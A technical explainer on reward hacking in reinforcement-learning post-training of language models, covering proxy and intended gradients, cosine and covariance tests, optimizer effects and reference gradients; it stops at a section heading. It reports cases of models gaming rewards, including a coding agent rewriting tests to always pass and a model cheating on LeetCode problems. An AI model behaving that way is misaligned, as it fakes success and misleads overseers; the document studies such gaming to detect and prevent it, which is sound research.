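# Measuring when proxy gradients point away from the intended objective during training

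## Background: proxy rewards, gradients and harmful training steps

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. First the model learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, developers adjust it towards the behaviour they want, increasingly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is usually a proxy reward, which stands in for an intended objective such as a helpful answer or a working program. A training run can keep raising the proxy reward while the model gets worse at the intended objective.

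To a first approximation, a training step harms the intended objective when its direction opposes the one that would improve that objective fastest. Multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once, has tools for measuring and reducing this kind of opposition. Applying them to a proxy and its target is difficult because nobody can compute exactly which direction would improve the target fastest.

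### From sampled outputs to an update

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model has billions of them, and θ denotes the full list. The model is then a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and training moves it through that space in steps.

Let J(θ) be the score that the model earns on average. The gradient of J, written ∇J(θ), is a list as long as θ that gives, for each parameter, how quickly J rises as that parameter increases. Together the entries form an arrow pointing in the direction of steepest increase. Training moves a short way along the arrow, computes a new arrow at the new point, and repeats. One such move is an update, or step:

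θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The learning rate α sets how far the step goes. It has to be small because the gradient describes J only near the current point, and a long step can overshoot and lower J.

Reinforcement learning needs an extra trick, since a reward is a single number attached to a finished piece of text and carries no information about which parameters to change. The standard answer is the policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. The model, called the policy in this literature, receives a prompt x and samples several outputs. Each sampled output y is a rollout. A scorer gives every rollout a reward, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, for example the average reward of the other rollouts on the same prompt. What remains is the advantage A(x, y), a measure of how much better than usual the rollout did. The algorithm then works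 out which direction in parameter space would make that particular output more probable. This is an ordinary gradient, because the probability π(y | x) comes from the model itself. Multiplying each direction by its advantage and averaging gives the estimate:

∇J(θ) ≈ average over rollouts of A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If all rollouts on a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

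The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then rates the rollouts. Most RLHF set-ups also subtract a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, with the drift measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rates the rollouts. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the task is to write a function, the reward is 1 if the code passes the unit tests. The policy-gradient method is the same in both cases, and the reward is its only information about the output's quality.

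### Proxy reward, intended objective and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score used to train the model. The intended objective is what the designers want the model to do, which they usually cannot score in full during training. For a model with parameters θ, J_P(θ) is the average proxy reward and J_I(θ) is the average value of the intended objective. The proxy gradient ∇J_P is the direction of change in θ that raises J_P fastest, and the intended gradient ∇J_I is the direction that raises J_I fastest.

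A reward model is a proxy because it is a fallible prediction of what some paid annotators preferred. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classes automatic checks as proxies too, because mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and because no set of unit tests covers every case. Lambert is less concerned about automatic checks, and notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty as their reward functions became harder to over-optimize. The two views are compatible, because a check can be hard to game on what it covers and still leave most of the intended objective unchecked. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a coding agent that rewrites the tests so that they always pass.

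Suppose a company wants summaries that are quick to read and leave out nothing important, and rewards its model for brevity because brevity is easy to measure. At first this works, since the early summaries are padded and cutting the padding helps the reader. Once the padding is gone, the model can earn more reward only by cutting facts. Something similar happened in a deployed job-search engine. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes how its developers trained a summariser with a length penalty alongside a relevance reward. Job descriptions could be compressed a great deal, but performance almost always fell sharply somewhere beyond 93 to 95 per cent compression. The developers could see the fall because they had a second measure. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a cruder version in mathematical reasoning, where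 a penalty on every token may lead a model to stop early instead of solving the problem. Other proxies encourage length instead. Human raters tend to favour long answers, reward models learn this preference, and Wang and colleagues list padding among the most common results.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's flaws while doing worse on the intended objective. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as improving a proxy through shortcuts rather than by solving the task. Two attempts at an exact definition are useful because they differ on what counts as reward hacking.

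*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the average of the first reward while lowering the average of the second. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such switch exists. If the robot may randomise its behaviour freely, however, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant.

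That theorem establishes that a bad move exists somewhere among all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes, so whether a real run ever makes such a move remains an empirical question.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition under which almost everything is hackable does not pick out the failures people worry about. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two correlate under normal driving, but when trained to maximize the proxy, the controlled cars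 learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic ran fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and total commute time was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. They also ran a language-model experiment with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy with no penalty for drift lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, whereas the best run with the usual KL penalty reached 16.81. The penalty helps a good deal, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that it also limits how much the model can learn.

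### Four kinds of training step

Both definitions compare whole policies. The same comparison works for the model just before and just after a single update, and it sorts updates into four kinds.

| | Intended objective rises | Intended objective falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Useful step: training works as hoped | **Harmful step** |
| **Proxy reward falls** | Unrewarded gain: the model improves and the score misses it | Plain failure: the training curve dips |

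With an exact proxy gradient and a small enough step, the proxy reward cannot fall, so the bottom row would be empty. In practice, the proxy reward sometimes falls because algorithms estimate the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, learning rates are finite, and penalties such as the KL term pull the update away from the pure proxy gradient. We focus on harmful steps because they look exactly like useful ones on the training curve, whereas a plain failure shows up as a drop in the proxy score when averaged over enough rollouts.

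This example uses invented numbers to show how an ordinary update becomes harmful. The proxy reward for a summary is 1 minus one hundredth of its length in words, and a careful reader's rating stands for the intended objective. The model is currently equally likely to produce any of four summaries of one document, and the update can shift each probability separately.

| Length in words | Proxy reward | Advantage | Reader's rating | Probability before | Probability after |
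|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 25% | 22% |
| 60 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 25% | 24% |
| 40 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 25% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 28% |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the average rating falls from 0.55 to 0.536. The update is exactly what the policy gradient prescribes. Earlier in training, under the same reward, the four summaries are 100, 90, 80 and 70 words long, and the reader rates them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The same shifts in probability from longer summaries to shorter ones then raise both averages, the proxy reward from 0.15 to 0.16 and the rating from 0.55 to 0.56. The proxy is the same in both cases, but the update affects the rating differently because the model is producing different summaries.

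This fits the usual pattern of over-optimization, which Lambert sketches as a proxy score that keeps climbing while real quality rises, peaks and then declines. Useful steps dominate before the peak and harmful ones after it. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

An error in the reward does not necessarily make a training step harmful. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified model of policy-gradient training and found that wrong rewards can be harmful, harmless or even helpful. A wrong score on an output that the model almost never produces has almost no effect, because the output's probability scales its contribution to the gradient. A score that is too low for a mediocre but common output can speed up real progress, because a fair score would have drawn the model towards that output and held it there for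 a long time. Counting the cases in which proxy and target disagree is therefore a poor way to predict what the next update will do, and one has to examine the update itself.

### Two known tasks, or a proxy and its target

Researchers in multi-task learning began studying updates because their tasks share one set of parameters, θ, so an update made for one task also changes the model for the others. Separate models sometimes do better than one trained jointly. Optimization theory already had the mathematics for handling several gradients at once. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Fliege and Svaiter in 2000 through Désidéri in 2012 to Sener and Koltun, who applied it to multi-task learning in 2018. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two task gradients as conflicting when they point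 away from each other, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Its algorithm, PCGrad, then removes the conflicting part of each.

In that setting the designers know both objectives and care about both. Each task has its own data and loss, so computing its gradient is routine. Yu and colleagues want a high average across all tasks, and they state that conflict is not harmful on its own, since a step that slightly worsens one task and greatly improves another still raises the average.

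Neither condition holds for a proxy reward and the intended objective. No score fully measures the intended objective, so its gradient is unknown and any comparison has to use an estimate. The proxy reward also has no value of its own, so when a harmful step raises it and lowers the intended objective, the increase does not offset the loss.

The summariser can fall under either description, depending on what its owners want. Chen and colleagues trained models on 92,858 pairs of summaries with two goals, quality as judged by human annotators and conciseness, which always favours the shorter summary. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the annotators preferred the longer summary. Chen and colleagues treat both goals as things a user may really want, with weights the user chooses, so giving up some quality for a shorter text is a legitimate trade. If they had rewarded shortness only as a sign of good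 editing, the same trade would be a loss, but the angle between the two gradients could be the same, so a trainer cannot use the angle to tell the two situations apart.

This difference also matters for methods that fix conflicts between gradients. A method that treats both gradients the same way protects each objective from the other. This is sensible when both objectives are tasks, but it makes less sense for a proxy and its target, because the method also protects the proxy from the target.

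## What the angle between two gradients says about one step

If a trainer knew the intended gradient exactly, a short calculation would show whether a sufficiently small update helps or harms the intended objective. Real trainers have only noisy estimates of that gradient. Even a perfect estimate would leave the test with weaknesses, because a step has a finite length and an optimizer rarely moves the model along the raw gradient.

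### The first-order test

Write g_P for the proxy gradient and g_I for the intended gradient at the current parameters. An update moves the parameters by αu, where u is the direction that the optimizer chooses and α is the learning rate. Parameter k moves by αu_k, and the objective J_I changes by about that distance times its slope in that parameter. Adding up over all parameters gives

J_I(θ + αu) − J_I(θ) ≈ α (g_I,1 u_1 + g_I,2 u_2 + …) = α ⟨g_I, u⟩

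The sum of products, ⟨g_I, u⟩, is the inner product of the two lists. A small enough step raises the intended objective if the inner product is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative. *Recon* (2023) gives the same formula for two tasks, with the sign reversed because it uses losses, which training is meant to lower.

For plain gradient ascent on the proxy, u is g_P. The proxy reward then rises by about α⟨g_P, g_P⟩, which is never negative, so the step is harmful exactly when ⟨g_I, g_P⟩ is negative.

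If a model has only two parameters, and the proxy gradient is (3, 1) and the intended gradient is (−1, 2), their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. A step along the proxy gradient with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the proxy reward by about 0.1 and lowers the intended objective by about 0.01. Only the change in the first parameter is harmful. It lowers the intended objective by about 0.03, while the change in the second raises it by about 0.02.

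### What the cosine adds and what it discards

The inner product depends on how long the two gradients are. Doubling every reward doubles g_P and therefore the inner product, though the direction of training is the same. The cosine removes this dependence by dividing by both lengths:

cos(g_I, g_P) = ⟨g_I, g_P⟩ / (‖g_I‖ ‖g_P‖) = −1 / (√5 × √10) ≈ −0.14

The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a trainer can compare it across training steps, reward scales and models. In the example, it corresponds to an angle of about 98 degrees. Most of the proxy step is at right angles to the intended gradient and has no first-order effect on the intended objective. The component that points against the intended gradient makes up only 2 per cent of the step's squared length.

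The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so it adds nothing when the only question is whether a step does harm. It is useful for judging how directly two objectives oppose each other, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm. If the intended gradient were (−0.01, 0.02), the cosine would still be −0.14, but the same step would do a hundredth of the harm. A step with a mildly negative cosine where the intended objective is steep can therefore do much more harm than one with a strongly negative cosine where the objective is nearly flat.

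Yu and colleagues therefore measure the lengths separately. Their gradient magnitude similarity is twice the product of the two lengths divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when the lengths match and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. In the example it is 0.94. Multiplying the proxy reward by 100 reduces the similarity to 0.014 but does not change the cosine. Because the measure is symmetric, it does not show which gradient is longer, and a trainer who wants to know how much a step harms the intended objective still needs the inner product.

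### How curvature can overturn the sign

The first-order formula treats the objective as a straight slope. Real objectives bend, and the next term in the expansion accounts for this:

J_I(θ + αu) − J_I(θ) ≈ α ⟨g_I, u⟩ + ½ α² c

Here c is the curvature of J_I along u, meaning how quickly the slope in that direction changes as the parameters change. Halving the learning rate halves the first term and quarters the second, so if the step is short enough, the inner product determines whether J_I rises or falls. With a longer step, the curvature term can outweigh the first term and reverse the sign of the change.

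Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the gradient of the objective changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then the objective changes by at least

α ⟨g_I, u⟩ − ½ L α² ‖u‖²

A positive inner product therefore guarantees that the objective does not fall if α is at most 2⟨g_I, u⟩ / (L‖u‖²). The same argument with the signs reversed gives the limit below which a negative inner product guarantees harm. In the example ‖u‖² is 10, and if L is also 10, the step (3, 1) is certain to lower the objective at any learning rate below 0.02. At exactly 0.02, the most favourable curvature that L permits, +100, would cancel the first-order decrease, and at higher rates it would make the objective rise.

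Both limits shrink as the inner product approaches zero. When the two gradients are almost at right angles, only a very short step is guaranteed to change the intended objective in the direction indicated by the inner product's sign.

The learning rate is also a poor guide to how far the model moves in one step. The length of a step grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so an optimizer that changes each of a billion parameters by about one millionth moves the model a distance of about 0.03. The curvature term depends on that total distance.

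Near a peak of the intended objective, the curvature is usually negative, so a step that looks useful can overshoot, and a step that looks harmful does more harm than the first-order formula predicts. With a curvature of −100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the step (3, 1) lowers the intended objective by 0.015 when the formula predicts 0.01. At a rate of 0.1, the drop is 0.6 when the formula predicts 0.1. Yu and colleagues describe the same effect between tasks, where high curvature leads a trainer to overestimate the gain to the dominant task and underestimate the damage to the other. They average curvature along the whole step, so their measure also includes curvature beyond the starting point. Over-optimization begins around a peak of the intended objective, so the first-order test is likely to be too optimistic where a trainer would want to rely on it.

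### The optimizer changes the direction

People who train large models rarely step along the raw gradient. They often use the optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam moves each parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so parameters whose gradients have been large move less per unit of gradient.

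Suppose that past gradients were ten times as large for the example's first parameter as for its second. Adam then multiplies the two coordinates by 0.1 and 1, apart from a common factor. If we ignore the averaging of past gradients for now, the update changes from (3, 1) to (0.3, 1). Its inner product with the intended gradient is 0.3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.7, which is positive, so the update no longer conflicts with the intended gradient.

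| Update | Direction u | Inner product with (−1, 2) | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy gradient | (3, 1) | −1 | Falls |
| Coordinates scaled by 0.1 and 1 | (0.3, 1) | +1.7 | Rises |
| Adam's very first step | (1, 1) | +1 | Rises |

In the last row, Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own size, leaving only its sign, because on the first step each average contains a single gradient. The proxy reward rises in all three rows, and the cosine between the two gradients is −0.14 in each. A trainer who looked only at the cosine would conclude that all three steps are harmful, when only one is.

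The raw gradients can also agree when the optimizer's step is harmful. If the raw proxy gradient were (0.3, 1), it would agree with the intended gradient, but an optimizer that multiplied the coordinates by 10 and 1 would turn it into the harmful step (3, 1). *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-task problem where this happens. The multi-task method picks a direction that suits both tasks, but Adam's rescaling turns it into a step that raises the first task's loss.

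They also prove exactly when such a reversal is possible. The condition compares the sum of the positive contributions to the inner product with the sum of the negative ones, ignoring sign. Some rescaling of the coordinates with a given ratio of largest to smallest factor can cancel the inner product or reverse its sign if and only if that ratio is at least the larger sum divided by the smaller. In the example the sums are 3 and 2, so a ratio of 1.5 is enough to cancel the conflict, and Adam's ratio is 10. If the cosine has absolute value c, the ratio must be at least (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is about 1.3 for a cosine of 0.14, 3 for 0.5 and 19 for 0.9.

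Liu and colleagues note that Adam's scale factors routinely span several orders of magnitude in trained networks, and they correctly conclude that even well-aligned objectives meet the condition. But meeting the condition only means that some arrangement of the factors would flip the sign. Adam's actual factors flip it only if the larger ones fall mostly on parameters where the two gradients conflict. If the factors were unrelated to which parameters conflict, a cosine of 0.9 would probably keep its sign, but a cosine close to zero could change sign even if the factors were only slightly uneven.

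A more basic reason to distrust the angle between two raw gradients is that it depends on the units of the parameters. If the first parameter in the example is expressed as a number ten times as large, with the model otherwise unchanged, its slopes shrink tenfold. The gradients become (0.3, 1) and (−0.1, 2), and their inner product is now +1.97. The inner product of the intended gradient with the actual movement of the parameters does not depend on the units, because a change of units that divides a slope by ten also multiplies the corresponding movement by ten.

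Momentum, Adam's averaging of past gradients, changes the step's direction again. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that the latest gradient often makes up only a tenth of the average, so correcting it barely affects the step. Suppose a trainer adjusts the latest proxy gradient in the example to (2.8, 1.4), which is at right angles to the intended gradient and therefore harmless at first order. If the average of earlier gradients is still (3, 1), the combined direction is (2.98, 1.04). Its inner product with the intended gradient is −0.9, so nine tenths of the conflict remains.

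Zhou and colleagues observed this effect when training on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The balancing method FairGrad produced a combined gradient that conflicted with neither task, but after momentum was applied, the direction was less aligned with both. Switching momentum off under Adam improved the average score for all four multi-task methods they tried, though for two of them the gain was smaller than the spread between random seeds. But under Muon, another optimizer, switching it off made all four much worse.

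Muon also reshapes the update, but it works on whole weight matrices instead of single parameters. It splits the update to each matrix into independent directions and gives them all roughly equal strength. If (3, 1) were the diagonal of a two-by-two gradient matrix, Muon would turn it into (1, 1), which again has a positive inner product with (−1, 2).

Momentum can even move a model against the objective it is training on. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) calls this a temporal conflict between the current gradient and the accumulated past gradients. Its remedy is to drop every coordinate where the update and the current gradient have different signs, then enlarge the rest to compensate. This protects the training objective but not an intended objective left out of training, because dropping coordinates is another rescaling of the update and can raise or lower its inner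 product with g_I.

To find out whether a step is harmful, a trainer therefore has to test the step itself by saving the parameters before the update, subtracting them from the parameters afterwards, and taking the inner product of the difference with the intended gradient. The difference includes the effects of everything that shaped the update, such as rescaling, momentum and any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

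### The covariance law

In reinforcement learning, one version of the first-order test requires only scores, not gradients. Lu and Jiang derive it for models trained on several rewards combined into one. Their derivation does not depend on how the training score was made, so it also applies when that score is a proxy reward.

Fix one prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives output y, s(y) the proxy reward of that output and r(y) its value on the intended objective. Lu and Jiang define an idealised update that chooses a new distribution q over outputs so as to maximise

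average of s under q − (1/η) × KL(q ‖ p)

The second term penalises moving away from the current model, and η plays the part of the learning rate. The best q has a simple form. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(ηs(y)) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When η is small, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, and the new probabilities are approximately

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

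where s̄ is the average proxy reward before the update. Outputs that score above average become more likely in proportion to their advantage. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over all outputs gives the change in the intended objective:

change in average r ≈ η × Σ p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η × Cov(r, s)

To first order, the intended objective rises when the proxy reward and the intended value have positive covariance over the model's own outputs, meaning that outputs with a high proxy reward tend to have high intended value as well. It falls when the covariance is negative. With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the average of those computed within each prompt. Pooling outputs from different prompts would be misleading, because easy prompts score well on both measures whatever the model does.

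This law holds for the summariser from the background section. For the harmful update, the covariance between the proxy reward and the reader's rating is −0.035. The shifts in probability correspond to η = 0.4, so the law gives a change of −0.014 in the average rating, which matches the actual fall. For the padded summaries earlier in training, the covariance is +0.0125.

Lu and Jiang assume that r is bounded and that the average of e^(ηs) is finite for small η. Both conditions hold whenever the scores stay within a fixed range. The assumptions about the idealised step are more demanding. The step has to be small, because the law omits a remainder that grows with η². It also has to change the probability of every output separately. A neural network cannot do this because all outputs share the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers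 and of answers to other prompts.

Lu and Jiang prove that the law also holds for a natural gradient step in a model that has one adjustable number per output. The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much the output probabilities change, not by how far the parameters move. An ordinary gradient step in the same model follows a slightly different rule that weights each output by the square of its probability, so common outputs count for more.

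A natural gradient step and an ordinary gradient step on the same proxy can move the intended objective in opposite directions. Suppose three outputs have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, proxy rewards 0, 2 and −1, and intended values 0, 1 and 2. The covariance between proxy reward and intended value is −0.03, so the natural gradient step lowers the intended objective. The inner product of the two ordinary gradients is about +0.014, so the ordinary gradient step raises it. As with Adam, the sign of the change depends on how the trainer turns the scores into an update, as well as on the scores themselves.

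Evidence from a related law suggests that this matters in practice. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives, also under the natural gradient, that entropy falls in proportion to the covariance between an output's log-probability and its advantage. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) checked a covariance law of this kind against real training and found that it tracked changes in entropy only weakly. They suspect this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while they used a different optimizer. Lu and Jiang's law also had mixed results in their own training runs, where the sign of the covariance flagged some declining objectives and missed others.

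### What clipping changes

Popular algorithms such as PPO and GRPO sample a batch of rollouts and may then make several updates with it. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. To keep the current model from drifting too far on old data, the algorithm computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a window, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. With that window, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

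Clipping therefore only removes terms from the update. In the covariance, a clipped advantage replaces the raw score. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective that would improve without clipping still will not decline, to first order, if the removed part of the gradient is small enough compared with the margin of improvement. By the same inequality, an objective that would decline without clipping still will not improve, to first order, if the removed part is small enough compared with the margin of decline. They recommend keeping the removed part small by controlling the learning rate or normalising rewards.

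This reassurance is weakest when the covariance is close to zero, because even a small deletion can then exceed the margin. Clipping deletes the most when many samples with large advantages have ratios outside the window, and successful exploits have large advantages. On the first update from a fresh batch, however, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping deletes nothing.

### A rare exploit

Lu and Jiang's simplest case shows how the covariance behaves while a model learns to exploit its reward. The model has two possible outputs, a good one and a bad one, and gives the bad one with probability p. The covariance is then

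Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p) × (r_good − r_bad) × (s_good − s_bad)

If the good output scores higher on the intended objective and the bad one scores higher on the proxy reward, the two differences have opposite signs and the covariance is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Each update adds η(s_bad − s_good) to the log-odds of the bad output, so its probability approaches 1.

Let the good output have an intended value of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, and let the exploit have an intended value of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. With η = 0.1 and an exploit that starts at 1 per cent, training goes as follows.

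| Probability of the exploit | Covariance | Average intended value | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.90 | 24 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 46 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 68 |
| 0.99 | −0.0099 | 0.01 | 92 |

The signal is weakest at the start, when a trainer could still prevent nearly all of the damage. It is about 25 times as strong at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent, but by then the model has lost half of its intended value. The signal then fades, and the covariance is the same at 99 per cent as at 1 per cent. A low reading can therefore mean that the damage has barely begun or that it is almost complete.

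The covariance correctly measures the harm that the next small update will do, which is small while an exploit is rare. In practice, a rare exploit is also hard to catch, since a group of eight rollouts has a 92 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

Rescaling the signal reduces the covariance's dependence on p but doesn't remove it. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards on the same prompt, which changes the covariance in this example to −√(p(1 − p)). The covariance is then about −0.1 when p is 1 per cent and −0.5 when p is 50 per cent, a fivefold difference instead of a 25-fold one. The correlation, which divides the covariance by both standard deviations, is −1 for every p between 0 and 1. Correlation normalises covariance as the cosine normalises the inner product, and both discard the size of the harm.

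The law describes one small update, but it can be extended to a whole run. In the idealised model, the intended objective changes at a rate equal to the covariance under the model's current distribution, so the total change is the sum of these covariances over training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the rate of change reverses sign at most once as pressure on the proxy increases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a covariance to compare a model fully trained on a proxy with one trained on the true reward, and finds that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting weakens. A harmless covariance at the starting model is therefore a poor predictor of the final result when that penalty is weak.

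Real models produce more than two outputs, which delays the signal further. Suppose the covariance between proxy reward and intended value is +0.05 among honest outputs, and the exploit always earns a proxy reward 1 point above the honest average and an intended value 1 point below it. If the exploit has probability p, the overall covariance is (1 − p)(0.05 − p). When p is 1 per cent, this is about +0.04, so the test correctly classes the next update as useful, although that update also makes the exploit more common. If the honest outputs keep the same covariance, the sign turns negative only when the exploit passes 5 per cent, which is when the intended objective peaks.

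## Obtaining and estimating a gradient for the intended objective

Every version of the first-order test needs some information about the intended objective, and a training run on a proxy reward produces none. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier (a program that accepts or rejects answers) that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier but different correct answers, so that every accepted answer is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. The model earns the same rewards in both, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and a monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the versions. No correction computed from the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without a loss of correct ones, because the accepted answers that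 are right in one version could be wrong in another, and vice versa.

A trainer therefore has to bring in trusted data from outside the run and compute a reference gradient from it.

### Where a reference gradient can come from

The most direct way to estimate the intended gradient is to use expert labels. Experts mark each rollout in a sample right or wrong, and these marks replace the reward in the policy-gradient formula. New labels are needed throughout training, because the model may soon stop producing the outputs that were labelled. Moya and colleagues tested how few labels might be enough. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong hint that would pass if copied. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but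 only 2.2 per cent were correct. When a correction used the true label of every accepted answer, correctness rose to 97.2 per cent, and with a random quarter of those labels it was still 95.2 per cent. These labels were exact, but real annotators make mistakes, and a systematic mistake, such as a preference for long answers, turns their labels into another proxy.

Using a stronger reward model requires computing time instead of expert time. Laidlaw and colleagues used one as the true reward in the experiment described earlier. In a real run, the stronger model and the proxy may have learned from similar preference data and may share errors. Where they do, the reference gradient and the proxy gradient both point towards the exploit.

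When it is impractical to run the stronger scorer on every rollout, a trainer can apply it to a sample. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies this arrangement, with a weak reward for every rollout and a strong verifier for a few. The method divides each correction by the probability of a check to account for the unchecked rollouts, so if the verifier checks one rollout in ten, every correction counts ten times. The resulting update is right on average, but it depends heavily on which rollouts the verifier checks. One correction of this kind did worse in training, which the paper attributes to the randomness of the estimate and the allocation of checks, since the expected update was the same as with a full audit.

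For some narrow tasks, developers can write an evaluation with no loopholes. Writing it takes work, but producing each score then takes almost no effort. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) turns executable policy rules into exact rewards for a model's decisions and for its explanations of them. The paper degrades this scorer in seven ways that mirror how practitioners build verifiers. A version that checked only the final decision was no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. A version that lacked one recent rule got about a tenth of 124,416 cases wrong, so even an exact evaluation becomes a proxy if nobody updates it when the rules change.

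Exact evaluations also apply to only a narrow range of tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a testbed that records both a true reward and a hackable one. After training there, one seven-billion-parameter model also cheated on LeetCode programming problems, where the testbed's true reward does not apply. It cheated in 14 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

Examples of correct or safe behaviour need no scorer at all. The reference gradient is the direction that makes the examples more probable, and one set of examples can serve for a whole run. Deng and colleagues build a subspace from clean examples in this way, and some projection methods use safety examples. But this direction matches the intended gradient only in a special case. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, which is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers y. Since the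 gradient of π(y) is π(y) ∇ log π(y), it follows that

∇p = p × (average of ∇ log π(y) over the model's own correct answers)

Examples that the model wrote and somebody checked give exactly the right gradient direction for the prompt they answer. Examples written by experts also pull the model towards the experts' vocabulary, formatting and length. The gradient of a proxy that rewards a professional tone could therefore align with a reference gradient computed from expert examples without making the answers more accurate.

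### Why not simply train on the trusted data?

A trainer who has the intended gradient usually still needs the proxy, because trusted data is scarce and a model trained on a small set tends to memorise it. If it is practical to rate every rollout with the trusted scorer, the trainer should replace the proxy with that scorer. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two uses of one small set, the problems of a 2022 mathematics competition. Training on the problems directly gave the better score on that competition, but using them only to choose among other training problems gave better scores on competitions that the model had not seen.

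In another of their experiments, ten trusted problems, though too few to teach the model much directly, were enough to guide the selection of training problems from many thousands of others. The model solved 32.7 per cent of test problems in Countdown, a number game, compared with 34.0 per cent when 100 trusted problems guided the selection and 10.4 per cent when the selection was random.

Noise is another reason to use the reference gradient only as a veto on proxy updates. Following a noisy gradient moves the model along the noise too, whereas an error in a veto either rejects a good update or accepts a bad one that the trainer would have applied anyway. A veto can still overfit, because thousands of accept-or-reject decisions based on the same few examples favour updates that suit those examples. The trainer therefore still needs separate data to judge the final model.

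### The origin of the veto: auxiliary tasks

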